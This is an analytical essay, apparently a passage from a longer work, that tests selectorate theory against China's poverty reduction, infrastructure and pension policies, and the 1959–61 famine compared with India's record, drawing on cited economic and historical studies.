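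After the campaign, the office that had run it became the National Administration for Rural Revitalization, according to the World Bank's *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), which the bank wrote with a research centre of China's cabinet. People who become poor can also turn to permanent programmes. *Policy Evaluation of China's New Rural Pension Program* used a discontinuity design and found that a rural pension introduced in 2009 raised older people's incomes and reduced poverty among them. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Rural Minimum Living Standard Guarantee (Dibao) program* (2017) found that the main cash allowance, dibao, missed many poor households in 2013 and paid many that were not poor. Around 2020, dibao and the two other main assistance programmes covered only 4.1% of the population.

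The targeted programme was large but came late. Between 2013 and 2019 the number of rural poor fell from 82 million to 6 million. Even if the programme caused all of that decline, it accounts for only a tenth of the fall since 1978.

### How much was recovery from Mao

If a government makes people poor and then stops, poverty falls, but the government has provided little new. Ravallion tried to measure how much of China's poverty around 1980 came from the policies of Mao Zedong, who collectivised farms, paid farmers little for grain and put heavy industry first. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed some 30–40 million people.

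Ravallion's comparison is with South Korea and Taiwan, which were also very poor in 1950 but kept family farms and relied more on markets. He estimates that 87.5% of people in China were poor in 1950, against 73.3% in the other two combined. By 1980 the rates were 41.6% and 0.3%. If poverty in China had fallen by as many percentage points as it did in South Korea and Taiwan, the Chinese rate in 1980 would have been

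87.5 − (73.3 − 0.3) = 14.5%.

Ravallion attributes about two-thirds of China's poverty in 1980 to the Maoist path, because the actual rate was 27.1 points higher than the 14.5% estimated without it. China reached 14.5% by 1990 on a poverty line of $0.90 a day, and by 2003 on a line of $1.40.

The method assumes that without Mao, China would have followed the same trend as its neighbours. Ravallion checked this by running the same calculation on earlier periods, back to 1820, when Mao's policies could not have mattered. The average "effect" was one percentage point, but his historical data are sparse and rely on GDP, which can grow faster than what households have to live on. When he assumed that only 75% of China's GDP growth reached households, he estimated poverty in 1980 at 51.9% and the damage from Mao's policies at 37 percentage points.

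Another weakness of the subtraction is that it leaves China with a poverty rate of at least 14.2% however well South Korea and Taiwan did, because their poverty could not fall below zero. If China had instead matched their proportional fall, its rate in 1980 would have been 0.4%, and nearly all its poverty would be Mao's doing. But South Korea and Taiwan are a demanding comparison. Their income per head rose more than fivefold in those 30 years, and they started with better-educated workers: 55% of South Korean and 29% of Taiwanese adults of working age had finished primary school in 1950, against 7% in mainland China. Mao's record on income would look less bad next to that of a typical poor country. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far China had fallen behind its most successful neighbours, but not of how much poorer it was than it would have been under any other government.

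The two-thirds figure is also a share of the poverty that existed in 1980, measured by a very low poverty line, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the 800 million people who rose above $1.90 a day were merely making up lost ground. Some of what Mao left behind was also useful. Bikales notes that by 1978 land was evenly distributed and almost every village had basic schools and health care, which helped farmers gain quickly once they could sell what they grew.

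### Did poverty rise in the 1990s?

Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China*, reject the usual account. They argue that a line of $1.90 a day is misleading for a socialist economy because the state kept food and housing cheap, so a dollar bought more of what poor people needed in China than in India. They use a line based on the local price of 2,100 calories a day with some protein and fat, a little clothing and heating, and three square metres of housing. By this measure, extreme poverty in China averaged 5.6% between 1981 and 1990, compared with 51% in India and 36.5% in Indonesia. It rose to 68% in 1995, after the government freed prices, and fell to around 5% by 2018.

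Their case is fairly good for the 1980s. In 1981, infants and children were less likely to die in China than in India, Indonesia, Brazil or Mexico, which is hard to explain if China had by far the most extreme poverty of the five. China ranked first or second in 25 of their 29 comparisons of health, schooling and other conditions in 1981 and 1990. But the exact poverty rate depends heavily on prices that nobody recorded. Moatsos had earlier doubted that people could buy enough at the official prices, and suggested that the true rate in the 1980s might have been about 60%. With another assumption about the cost of non-food goods, he got about 100%.

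The claim about the 1990s is much weaker. It rests on the cost of the basket rising from $0.35 a day in 1990 to $2.70 in 1995, nearly eightfold after allowing for general inflation. The evidence for how much faster basic goods rose in price than other goods comes from cities. Most Chinese people lived in the countryside, where many sold food and could gain from the higher food prices that hurt factory workers. Chen and Ravallion find that poverty fell in the mid-1990s, largely because the state stopped forcing farmers to sell so much grain below the market price. China's statistics bureau also keeps a price index for the rural poor that gives extra weight to food. This index began to rise faster than the general rural index only from about 2006, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly eightfold rise a decade earlier.

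If two-thirds of the population had suddenly become unable to afford subsistence, we would also expect higher death rates and poorer growth in children. Sullivan and colleagues check such indicators only for 1981 and 1990, before the supposed rise. *An extraordinary (but weak) claim about China's poverty reduction performance* (2024), a post on an economics blog, makes this objection and adds that literacy, life expectancy and food supply all improved between those two years. Price reform probably hurt some people, especially in cities, but the evidence does not support a poverty rate of 68%.

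The findings for the 1980s still matter for selectorate theory. If cheap food, housing and basic health care had already prevented much of the worst deprivation, poverty fell less after 1978 than the World Bank's figures suggest. But the theory would then have to explain why a small ruling group was already supplying these things to hundreds of millions of people under Mao.

### What is left for selectorate theory to explain

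Only a quarter of the fall in rural poverty by the 2010 standard came before 1990, so the early farm reforms account for at most that much. By the lowest poverty lines, they may account for most of the fall. The reforms gave farmers back control over land and harvests, a public good that requires little spending by a ruler and leaves him more to tax. It is harder to explain why the party kept collective farming for so long.

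The programmes for the poor are an anomaly for selectorate theory, but a small one. Money for a registered household is not a public good, nor is it a rent, since the household has no part in keeping Xi in power. A leader could easily have funded the programmes from what was left after rewarding supporters, because spending in the round that began in 2012 averaged about 0.2% of China's 2011 GDP a year.

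About two-thirds of the fall in poverty by the 2010 standard came between 1990 and 2013, mainly as people earned more from farms, factories and services and sent money home. Families and firms produced most of these gains, but three decades under Mao show that they could not have done so under just any party policy. The second premise therefore holds, in the limited sense that the party-state's choices made the gains possible. No study has established how much of the growth came from things the state supplied, such as roads, schools and secure contracts, and how much came from the state interfering less. The theory mainly has to explain why rulers with a small coalition kept to policies that made the whole country richer, and only to a small degree why they gave money to the poor.

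## Whether infrastructure and public services in China are public goods

The third premise is that the gains in welfare came from public goods, which reach everyone in the country. Clean air fits this definition well, since a government can't clean the air for its supporters alone. Railways and pensions fit it less well, because a railway can turn away people without tickets and a pension fund pays only its members. Economists call such things club goods, meaning that only members share them.

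Selectorate theory has no separate category for club goods, so whether one counts as a public or private good depends on who can join. A hospital that treats only senior officials works much like a private reward. A railway that carries anyone who pays a modest fare is close to a public good, because buying a ticket doesn't require loyalty to the leader.

### How one railway can be a public good and a source of rents

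The government can choose whom it pays to build a railway, no matter who rides it. Suppose a line costs 100 billion yuan, of which 90 billion is a fair price for the work and 10 billion is an overpayment to firms with friends in high office. If travellers gain 120 billion yuan from the line, the country has a net gain of 30 billion, of which the firms collect 10 billion as rent. If the line crosses empty land and travellers gain only 60 billion, the country loses 30 billion, but the firms still collect 10 billion.

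The rent in this made-up example doesn't depend on how many people take the train. A government that cared only about the public would build just the busy line, whereas a government looking for contracts to hand out would build both. There is therefore most reason to suspect this motive when a line has few passengers, although planners may also build such lines because they are too optimistic or want to help a poor region.

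### What the railways and roads are worth

China had 50,400 km of high-speed railway at the end of 2025, a third more than it had five years earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026). It invested 901.5 billion yuan in railways that year. Its expressways had reached 199,000 km, according to Xinhua's *China's expressway length reaches 199,000 km* (2026).

The most favourable estimate of the high-speed lines' value is from the World Bank. *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu 2019) puts the economic return on the 2015 network at 8% a year. An economic return counts benefits to everyone, such as the time passengers save, and leaves out fares, which only move money from passengers to the railway. With future amounts discounted at 7% a year, the benefits exceeded the costs by 662 billion yuan. Regional development accounts for 596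 billion of this surplus, and without it the network barely breaks even. The study didn't measure these regional gains but assumed, from research in other countries, that they add 20% to the other benefits.

The 8% return also depends on traffic. In 2015 each kilometre of line carried an average of 23 million passengers. At 15 million the return would have been about 5%, and at 7 million zero. The network has doubled in length since 2017, so the 8% may not hold for later lines. The World Bank had helped finance some of the lines it assessed.

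The same study gives good reasons to treat high-speed rail as nearly a public good. Fares are about a quarter of those in Europe, and people from a broad range of income groups use the trains. A high-speed ticket still costs three or four times as much as one on an ordinary train, which shuts out some of the poor. They still benefit, because passengers who switch to high-speed trains free up cheap seats on ordinary trains that used to be very hard to get.

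Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?*, which used World Bank and Asian Development Bank loan documents to study 74 road and 21 rail projects that China built between 1984 and 2008. Costs exceeded estimates by 30.6% on average. Among routes with traffic data, about two-thirds carried less traffic than forecast, by an average of 41.2%. The rest carried so much more than forecast that many were congested.

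To see what such errors do to a project, take its forecast ratio of benefits to costs and correct it for both:

actual ratio = forecast ratio × (actual traffic ÷ forecast traffic) ÷ (actual cost ÷ estimated cost).

Planners typically expected a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4 to 1.5. A project with a forecast ratio of 1.5, a traffic shortfall of 41.2% and a cost overrun of 30.6% ends up with a ratio of 1.5 × 0.588 ÷ 1.306, or about 0.68, so it returns about two-thirds of its cost. Of the 65 projects for which Ansar and colleagues could match costs with traffic, 55% had a ratio below 1, and only 28% did as well as planners had promised.

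Their main example is an expressway in the south-west between Yuanjiang and Mohei. It cost 24% more than planned, carried 49% less traffic than forecast and charged tolls 53% lower. They put its final ratio of benefits to costs at 0.3, even with a generous allowance for wider benefits. Adjusting the original forecast of 1.5 for all three errors gives almost exactly that figure, which suggests that they counted the low tolls as a lost benefit. But a toll that a driver doesn't pay is a loss only to the road's owner. Corrected for cost and traffic alone, the ratio is about 0.6, which is twice the published figure but still makes the road a bad investment.

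The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ansar and colleagues had no data on high-speed rail, and they judged most projects on early traffic, which could grow later. Both studies find that whether a route pays for itself depends on how busy it is. Together they suggest that China built many very useful lines, but also many that it should have built later or not at all.

Ansar and colleagues found no significant difference between cost overruns on the Chinese projects and on 806 projects in rich democracies. Wasteful building would support selectorate theory if it came from favours to contractors, but if large coalitions waste as much as small ones, overruns are poor evidence that a small coalition was collecting rents. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or date of the projects, and international lenders supervised the Chinese ones, so other Chinese projects may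 have had more inflated costs. The clearest difference was in speed, with Chinese projects taking 4.3 years on average, against 6.9 in the democracies, partly because officials gave less weight to safety and to the people whose land they took.

### Who gets the lines

If rulers use infrastructure to reward supporters, places with political influence should get more of it. *What the Railway Lobby Reveals About China's Political System* (Sixth Tone, 2022), an essay drawn from the book *Localized Bargaining*, describes how this happens with railways. Local governments propose most lines, and several ministries in Beijing can each block them. The environment ministry held up a line between Beijing and Shenyang for five years. To win approval, some local governments offer ministries cheap land, buildings for their staff or even money. Places without money may turn to retired revolutionaries. One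 surviving revolutionary made his or her birth county 41.1% more likely to win railway investment.

The power to approve a public good is thus a source of rents. Connections also affected who gained from the four trillion yuan stimulus that Beijing launched in 2008. Lei, in *The Political Resource Blessing*, found that cities with political ties to their superiors won more stimulus projects, invested more in infrastructure and took on more public debt than other cities.

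Favouritism may have affected when cities got high-speed rail more than whether they got it. During the 2010s the central government aimed to connect every city of more than one million people (Patel 2026, *High-speed rail construction and political incentives in China*). A programme that eventually reaches almost every large city is a poor way to reward a few of them, even if those with the best political connections are served several years early.

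Officials can also gain from a project through their careers. According to Patel, Lei and Zhou's *Private Returns to Public Investment* found that mayors who won approval for a subway were more likely to be promoted. Patel looked for the same effect in 103 approvals of regional high-speed lines and didn't find it. The simplest estimate is that approval lowered a mayor's chance of promotion within three years by 0.6 percentage points, from a base of 41%. The margin of error is about nine points either way, so the lines could still have helped or hurt careers noticeably. Even if Lei and Zhou are right about subways, promotion is an unusual kind of rent, because a mayor has to supply something useful to millions of passengers to earn it.

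However, officials' incentives varied with the kind of public good. In *Investment in environmental projects lowers mayors' career prospects, study finds*, Zuo reports on a study of the years 2000 to 2009, which found that spending on transport improved a mayor's prospects and spending on the environment harmed them. Officials therefore had more to gain from an airport than from cleaner air, although cleaner air is closer to a pure public good.

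### How local governments paid

High-speed lines usually belong to joint ventures between the national railway company and the provinces. According to Lawrence and colleagues, such a venture typically raises half its money from its owners and borrows the rest, and provinces often contribute land instead of cash. Cities earn money from the land around the station. Many put the station in open country, planned a "new town" around it and sold the plots to developers. At least 139 cities have such a new town. Research cited in the study found that a station raised the value of nearby land by about 3–13%. Some of the new towns filled up, but many failed because they were too far from the existing city or had too many homes and too few services.

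Local governments also set up companies, known as local government financing vehicles, to borrow on their behalf, which kept much of the debt out of the official accounts. Ansar and colleagues put official government debt at 55% of GDP in the mid-2010s and the true figure at 190–220%, after adding the debts of state-linked companies and banks. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes the debts of companies that had nothing to do with infrastructure and counts some money twice when banks borrow to lend to the same companies.

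Ansar and colleagues also predicted a national financial crisis unless China built less and chose its projects better. None had occurred by the end of 2025, when the economy was still growing 5% a year by official figures. But paying for public works with land has become harder. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) shows that the supply of state-owned land for construction fell 22.2% in 2025, and that second-hand homes lost value in all 70 large and medium-sized cities it monitors. Local governments continue to borrow heavily. According to a budget summary from the People's Government of Hunan Province, they plan to issue 4.4 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds in 2026. That is about 3% of GDP. Local governments are supposed to repay these bonds from the income of the projects the bonds fund, which is difficult if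 the projects resemble the weaker half of Ansar's sample.

This way of paying makes the building boom less puzzling for selectorate theory. In the theory, a ruler with a fixed budget must pay for a railway out of his supporters' rewards or his own share. Chinese cities could instead sell land that the railway had made more valuable, or borrow and leave the repayment to later officials. This lowers p, the price of public goods in the formula W/(W + p). If a city recovers 90% of a line's cost from land sales, p falls to a tenth of what it was, and the line becomes attractive even to a small coalition. The argument doesn't work for pensions and health insurance, which don't make land more valuable.

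### What hukou withholds

Hukou, the household registration system, ties a person's claim on many public services to a particular place. It no longer stops people from moving to find work, but those who move may lose access to some of these services. The National Bureau of Statistics counted 301 million migrant workers in China in 2025, of whom 180 million had left their home areas. The number of people living away from their place of registration is higher, because these figures exclude children, relatives without jobs and people who moved from one city to another.

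City schools are a club good whose members are mostly families already registered in the city. Migrants' children may attend lessons where their parents work and still be unable to sit the entrance examination for senior secondary school there. According to the news site 东北网 (2026), the government promised in its 2026 work report to relax the rules "based on local conditions" so that more of these children could sit the examination, and to give more migrants permanent urban residency.

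Pensions depend on occupation and hukou, as Gateway to Global Aging Data's *China Own Old-Age Benefits* explains. Salaried workers and the self-employed belong to the employees' scheme. Rural people, and urban people without a salary, belong to the residents' scheme. Civil servants have had their own arrangements. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, gives the average pensions for 2025 in *Investing in people, in Rmb20 instalments*. The figures for state subsidies come from Caixin Global's *How to Fix China's Rural Pension Crisis* (2025).

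| | Employees' schemes | Residents' schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Pension members, end of 2025 | 547 million | 529 million |
| Average monthly pension, 2025 | 3,498 yuan | 287 yuan |
| Pension compared with average income per person | 74% (urban income) | 14% (rural income) |
| State subsidy for pensions, 2024 | 1.02 trillion yuan | 479 billion yuan |
| Health insurance members, end of 2025 | 389 million | 942 million |

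The average employee pension is about 12 times the average resident pension. The Star's *A rare debate about inequality* (2026) uses government yearbook figures to report that city retirees receive almost 16 times as much as rural pensioners. Lower rural incomes explain only part of this gap, since an urban pension replaces about three-quarters of the average local income and a rural one about a seventh.

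Contributions explain another part of the gap between the two schemes' pensions. Employees and their employers pay in for decades, and a pension that people have paid for themselves isn't a political favour. But the state also adds tax money, and it adds more per member to the richer employees' scheme (about 1,870 yuan a year) than to the residents' scheme (905 yuan). A government that wanted only to relieve poverty among the old would give more to the poorer scheme.

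### Privileges at the top

Officials do better than either group. Public-sector retirees receive 80.1% of their former pay, compared with 35.3% for other retired employees, according to *Navigating the Inequities*, a study of Chinese pension policy. The gap remained after a 2015 reform. Health care has a similar top tier. Liu (2020), in *The Strategic Balance between the Public and Allies*, describes the 301 Hospital in Beijing, which treats senior party members and other prominent people according to their rank in one of its buildings. Hospitals across the country have wards for cadres.

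Liu argues that the Chinese leadership deliberately gives broad benefits to the public and exclusive ones to its allies. But better public services make those privileges less valuable. The 301 Hospital now sees almost five million patients a year, and the doctors who treat officials also treat ordinary people, who can buy a luxury room if they have the money. A place in the cadre ward was worth much more when the alternative was a bad hospital or none. On Liu's account, the leadership therefore has to compensate its allies whenever it does more for the public.

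The simplified model of selectorate theory leaves out this effect because it adds the satisfaction from public and private goods separately, as √x + √g. In the model, a private hospital bed is worth the same to an official however good the public hospitals are. If public and private goods are substitutes, as they often are in health care, every improvement in public services weakens the coalition's loyalty to the leader. This makes China's expansion of public services harder to explain, because the leader loses some of that loyalty in addition to spending the money.

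Liu tested the idea on provincial budgets during Xi's anti-corruption campaign. The campaign was popular with the public but cost officials income, so Liu expected the leadership to make up some of their loss at the public's expense. Investigations did reduce social spending. This fits the theory of compensation, but a province may also spend less during a purge because frightened officials avoid starting anything new.

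### Broad coverage with large gaps

The record on services supports two opposite readings. The first is that China contradicts selectorate theory because nearly everyone gets something. Basic health insurance covers 1.33 billion people, or 95% of the population, whereas the planned economy's social security system excluded farmers. In 2026 the state will pay 724 yuan towards the insurance of each member of the residents' scheme, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown of Li Qiang's Work Report & 2026 Budgets Report*. That is about 680 billion yuan for 942 million members. With the pension subsidy, the total is about 1.16 trillion yuan a year, or 0.8% of GDP. The same money would give each of the 205 full members of the Central Committee 5.7 billion yuan.

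The opposite reading is that benefits follow political weight, with officials receiving the most and farmers the least, as selectorate theory would predict. Recent reforms have done little to change that order. The lowest monthly pension in the residents' scheme rose from 55 yuan in 2009 to 163 yuan in 2026. Wu reports in *China's rural pensions in focus as lawmakers fight for farmers' fair share* that the latest increase was the third yearly rise of 20 yuan. At that pace, the pension will reach 343 yuan by 2035. Some participants in the annual meeting of the national legislature and its advisory body wanted 500–600 yuan by then, and a few wanted 1,000 yuan for farmers by 2030, but Xi has warned against "welfarism".

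Lack of money is only part of the reason. About 180 million people draw the residents' pension, according to Pekingnology. The 901.5 billion yuan that China invested in railways in 2025 would have given each of them about 420 yuan more a month, more than doubling the average pension. The comparison is slightly unfair because railways last for decades and earn fares, while pensions must be paid every year. But it shows that the leadership prefers public goods that help the economy grow to transfers that mainly help the old. Many of these pensioners supplied the labour for the country's early roads, reservoirs and ports, according to Pekingnology's *China's Farmers' Pensions and the Politics of Waiting*.

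The second reading is right about officials, whose pensions and hospital wards are private goods in the theory's sense. It is much less convincing about the gap between city workers and farmers. The employees' pension scheme has 547 million members, and a leader who depends on a few hundred people doesn't need a factory worker's support any more than a farmer's. Political weight may still explain the gap if it means the power to cause trouble, but the original theory doesn't include that power.

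The third premise is therefore true of basic health insurance and most of the infrastructure, even though insiders took rents from building the infrastructure. It is only partly true of schools and pensions, because the state offers them to nearly everyone but keeps the better versions for people with the right job or registration. The theory has less to explain than the headline coverage figures suggest, because coverage for a farmer can mean a pension of 163 yuan a month.

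## Famine and whether rulers learn of it: China and India compared

Protection from famine is a public good, since everyone is safer under a government that reliably sends food wherever the harvest fails. A government can plan a railway or a pension scheme years ahead, but to stop a famine it has to find out within months that people somewhere are running out of food. A ruler who wants to prevent famine therefore also needs accurate news, which the basic model of selectorate theory assumes is available.

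China and India were similarly poor around 1950. China then suffered the largest famine on record, while India has had no large famine since independence in 1947. Yet outside the famine years, life expectancy in China rose well above India's.

### Sen's argument

The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His explanation has four premises:

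1. A government that makes a serious effort can easily prevent a famine, for example by giving poor people paid work so that they can buy food.
2. Governments make that effort when they are under pressure.
3. Elections and opposition parties supply the pressure, because a government that lets people starve risks losing office.
4. A free press adds to the pressure and also tells the government where people are going hungry.

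A simple inequality shows how motive and news work together. Suppose relief costs a ruler C, an unchecked famine would cost him L, and he thinks the reports of hunger are true with probability q. He sends relief if

qL > C.

If C is 1 and L is 10, the ruler acts once he thinks the reports are more than 10% likely to be true. If L is 2, he waits until they seem more than 50% likely to be true. Elections raise L, and a free press raises q when the hunger is real. Selectorate theory can explain why L is low for a ruler with a small coalition, but it leaves out q.

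In *Amartya Sen on China and India* (2013), Sen says that a lucky country may get a friendly authoritarian government that makes smart decisions, as South Korea and Taiwan did, but that democracy makes good policy depend less on luck. He doesn't claim that every autocracy will have a famine.

### How the famine of 1959–1961 happened

By the end of the 1950s, Chinese villagers could not protect themselves against a bad harvest, and only the government could help a village that ran short of food. The state had banned private grain stores and markets, fed villagers in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving elsewhere, according to Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*.

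In 1957 the party launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies of the regime. Many were officials who had criticised party policy after Mao invited them to. The next year Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a drive to raise farm and industrial output quickly. The officials who had survived the purge competed to report record harvests. The reported national grain harvest was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025).

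These reports were dangerous because officials had to hand over 80–90% of a place's reported grain surplus. A hypothetical village that grows 100 tons and needs 70 would keep 74.5 tons if it reported honestly, because the state would take 85% of the 30-ton surplus. If it claimed 159 tons, its quota would rise to about 76 tons, leaving it with 24. In practice the state could not collect that much, but the total amount it took still rose by 40% between 1957 and 1959 while the harvest fell by 13%. When the promised grain didn't appear, local officials accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and cut off their rations. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* notes that they also beat people to death on suspicion of hoarding.

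The leaders in Beijing believed the country had about 100 million tons more grain than it did. China's net exports of cereals rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959. By Meng and colleagues' calorie figures, the grain exported in 1959 could have fed about 22 million people well for a year, or kept about 51 million alive.

False reports only partly excuse the leadership. In July 1959, months before the autumn grain collection, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised his concerns with his colleagues. Mao dismissed him, and the state collected its quotas as planned. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It usually kept city rations above subsistence, and most of the dead were villagers. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began importing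 food. Until then it had lacked both full information and a strong enough motive to act on what it knew, as one would expect from Sen's argument. Mao conceded in 1962 that without democracy the leaders could not know what was happening below them.

Official Chinese accounts blame the famine on natural disasters and the withdrawal of Soviet aid, according to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*. Bad weather reduced the harvest, but so did the Great Leap Forward, which moved workers and land out of farming.

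### How many people died

Estimates of the famine's death toll run from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. Other demographers put the toll at 23 million or about 30 million, and the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng puts it at around 35 million. A review in the London Review of Books, *Tombstone*, calls Dikötter's figure "not preposterous", although it is ten million higher than most experts' estimates.

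The estimates differ partly because many deaths went unrecorded, so researchers have to decide how many to add. They also have to decide how many people would have died without the famine. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers a three-year toll by about two million. Yang and Dikötter also drew on party archives that had long been closed to historians, while the demographers worked mainly from censuses and surveys.

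### Why places that grew more food suffered more deaths

Meng and colleagues argue that a poor harvest and high quotas alone can't explain the famine. After the state had taken its share in 1959, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed at most 804 to survive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. The 2,329 figure doesn't deduct seed or waste, so people had less to eat than that. But to push the average below survival level, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, several times what it officially took. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others.

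Meng and colleagues found that, among 19 Chinese provinces, those that grew more food per person had more deaths, but only in the famine years. They checked this with the 1990 census, since a severe famine leaves fewer survivors among people born just before or during it. Counties with better growing conditions had fewer such survivors, so the pattern is unlikely to come from falsified harvest or death figures.

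They attribute it to the way the state set quotas. The state aimed to take everything a region grew beyond its needs, so productive regions gave up a larger share. It also fixed each quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two years old, and could not easily lower the quota when a harvest failed. Their example has two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons. There is a 20% chance that harvests will be a fifth smaller than normal, and the state sets quotas that would give everyone equal amounts on average.

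| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat, normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat, poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the poor year, Region A goes hungry although it grew far more than Region B. The country has enough food, since an equal split would give each region 112 tons. Region A starves because its harvest fell by 50 tons, while Region B's fell by 34, and neither quota changed. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine's deaths.

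Beijing used fixed quotas partly because it did not trust its own officials. Local leaders often under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages, and a quota that did not depend on current reports gave them less reason to lie. But it also meant that an honest report of a failed harvest did not lower the quota.

He and Wu put more weight on fear. They studied about 1,400 counties and found that where the Anti-Rightist Campaign purged more people, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. To test whether the purge was the cause, they compared counties that the Communist army occupied just before and just after certain points in the civil war. The counties occupied later had more purge victims and more famine deaths. However, late occupation might have raised deaths in another way, since earlier research found that provinces the party took late were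 more likely to get zealous leaders. He and Wu found no sign that the purge changed who ran the counties, which makes fear among those who survived the purge a more likely explanation.

The two accounts conflict on one point, because inflated reports could not have raised quotas much if the state based them on old, verified harvests. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that exaggeration would still have mattered if the checks missed some of it. Their mechanism also accounts for less than half of the deaths.

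Ambition may have been one of these causes. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the Central Committee with those run by alternates, the rank below. Provinces under alternates had about 3% higher excess grain collection and about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. Promotion to full membership brought large privileges. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley 2011) explains that full members had less to strive for, because the next step was the Politburo, whose 20 or so members were mostly revolutionary veterans.

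If this is right, rewards for insiders helped to cause the famine, because provincial leaders took grain from farmers to win a place closer to the top. But the evidence is weak. In a formal notice in 2023, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that errors may make the core findings of *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared only officials close to the line between the two grades and found a gap three times as large. That design is better, but Kung also co-wrote the earlier article.

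### Ordinary deaths in India and China

Famine is a sudden rise in deaths from starvation, while chronic hunger weakens people year after year. The United Nations (2008) credits this distinction to Sen and the economist Jean Drèze, who found that India had done much better than China at preventing famine and much worse at keeping people alive in normal years. In 1986, India's death rate was 12 per thousand and China's was 7. With India's population of 781 million, the gap came to

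781 million × (12 − 7)/1,000 = 3.9 million deaths a year.

At that rate, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in the whole famine if the famine killed 29.5 million people, or about every 12 years if it killed 45 million. The calculation ignores differences in the ages of the two populations, but other measures also show higher mortality in India. In the 1980s, about 47 in every thousand Chinese children died before the age of five, compared with 154 in India.

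China was still very poor when it had the fastest sustained rise in life expectancy ever documented, between 1950 and 1980, according to *An exploration of China's mortality decline under Mao* (2015). The study compared provinces over time and found that rising school enrolment and public health campaigns together were associated with 55–70% of the fall in infant and child mortality. It describes these results as exploratory, and they don't prove cause.

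Much of the health work was simple. *Communicable disease control in China* reports that the state vaccinated over 512 million of its roughly 600 million people against smallpox between 1950 and 1952, and that by 1957 more than two-thirds of counties had an epidemic prevention station or a centre for controlling particular diseases. *Governance function analysis of the Patriotic Health Movement in China* says the movement mobilised the public to kill disease-carrying pests and protect water sources. Communes ran clinics staffed partly by "barefoot doctors", villagers with brief medical training.

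Democracy alone does not explain India's high mortality. Reddy's *Death in China* shows that life expectancy in other low-income countries was 44 years in 1962 and 52 in 1980, much closer to India's than to China's. China was therefore the exception, while India was fairly typical of poor countries. The Indian state of Kerala achieved results comparable to China's under an elected government by investing in schools and health care.

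### Hunger under democracy

Critics of Sen point out that voters and newspapers in India have tolerated widespread hunger for decades, which is hard to explain if democratic pressure works. The share of young Indian children who were underweight fell from about 53% in 1992–93 to 47% in 1998–99. India Together calculated that at that pace India would need another forty years to reach China's level of child nutrition.

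Sen replies that starvation makes headlines and gives the opposition an easy target, whereas a child who is slightly too thin does neither. There is some evidence that publicity also helps with ordinary hunger. Kulkarni, Pandey and Imai (2009) found that media exposure prompted public action in India and helped reduce child undernutrition. But Sen's reply narrows his argument to the claim that democracy protects people from sudden, visible disasters and helps with slower ones only if somebody turns them into a political issue.

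Other critics doubt the claim about famine itself. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, uses the 1966–67 crisis in the Indian state of Bihar as a counterexample. Defenders of India's record count Bihar among the places where public action averted a famine, so the dispute is partly about how many people have to die before a food crisis is a "substantial famine". Critics and supporters can also disagree about what counts as a democracy. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argues that Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe was a democracy in the sense that matters for the theory, despite harassment of journalists, because voters could still remove him and newspapers would have reported a famine. If Sen's supporters could reclassify a country after a famine struck, no famine could refute his claim. None of the disputed cases is close to China's famine in scale.

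### One party, two records

Selectorate theory correctly predicts that an Indian government will protect its people from famine, because it needs the votes of a very large number of them. But the theory also predicts better basic health care in India than in China, and for decades China's was better.

China's own history is a harder problem for the theory. The same party, under the same leader, vaccinated nearly everyone and then let tens of millions starve. China's score for coalition size barely changed, so it can't explain the contrast. Cost can't explain it either. Vaccination is cheap enough that even a ruler with a small coalition might provide it, but famine relief was also cheap because the state already had the grain.

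Coalition size can explain both the famine and the health gains only if the coalition shrank just before the famine and grew again soon after it. A defender of the theory could argue that it shrank during the Great Leap, because Mao cut the meetings of the Politburo Standing Committee from twice a week to six times a year, giving his colleagues fewer chances to object. But Mao ruled until 1976, and the health gains continued over three decades, including years when he dominated the party.

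A better explanation combines the theory with Sen's point about news. When a ruler with a small coalition suppresses the press and opposition parties to stop rivals from organising, he loses the people most likely to tell him that a policy is failing. This matters less for vaccination, because he already knows that everyone needs it. False vaccination reports leave some people unprotected, but when officials overstate a harvest, the state takes food that people need to survive. An autocracy should therefore be better at carrying out a simple plan than at noticing that a plan has gone wrong. The same weakness appeared later, when officials concealed epidemics.

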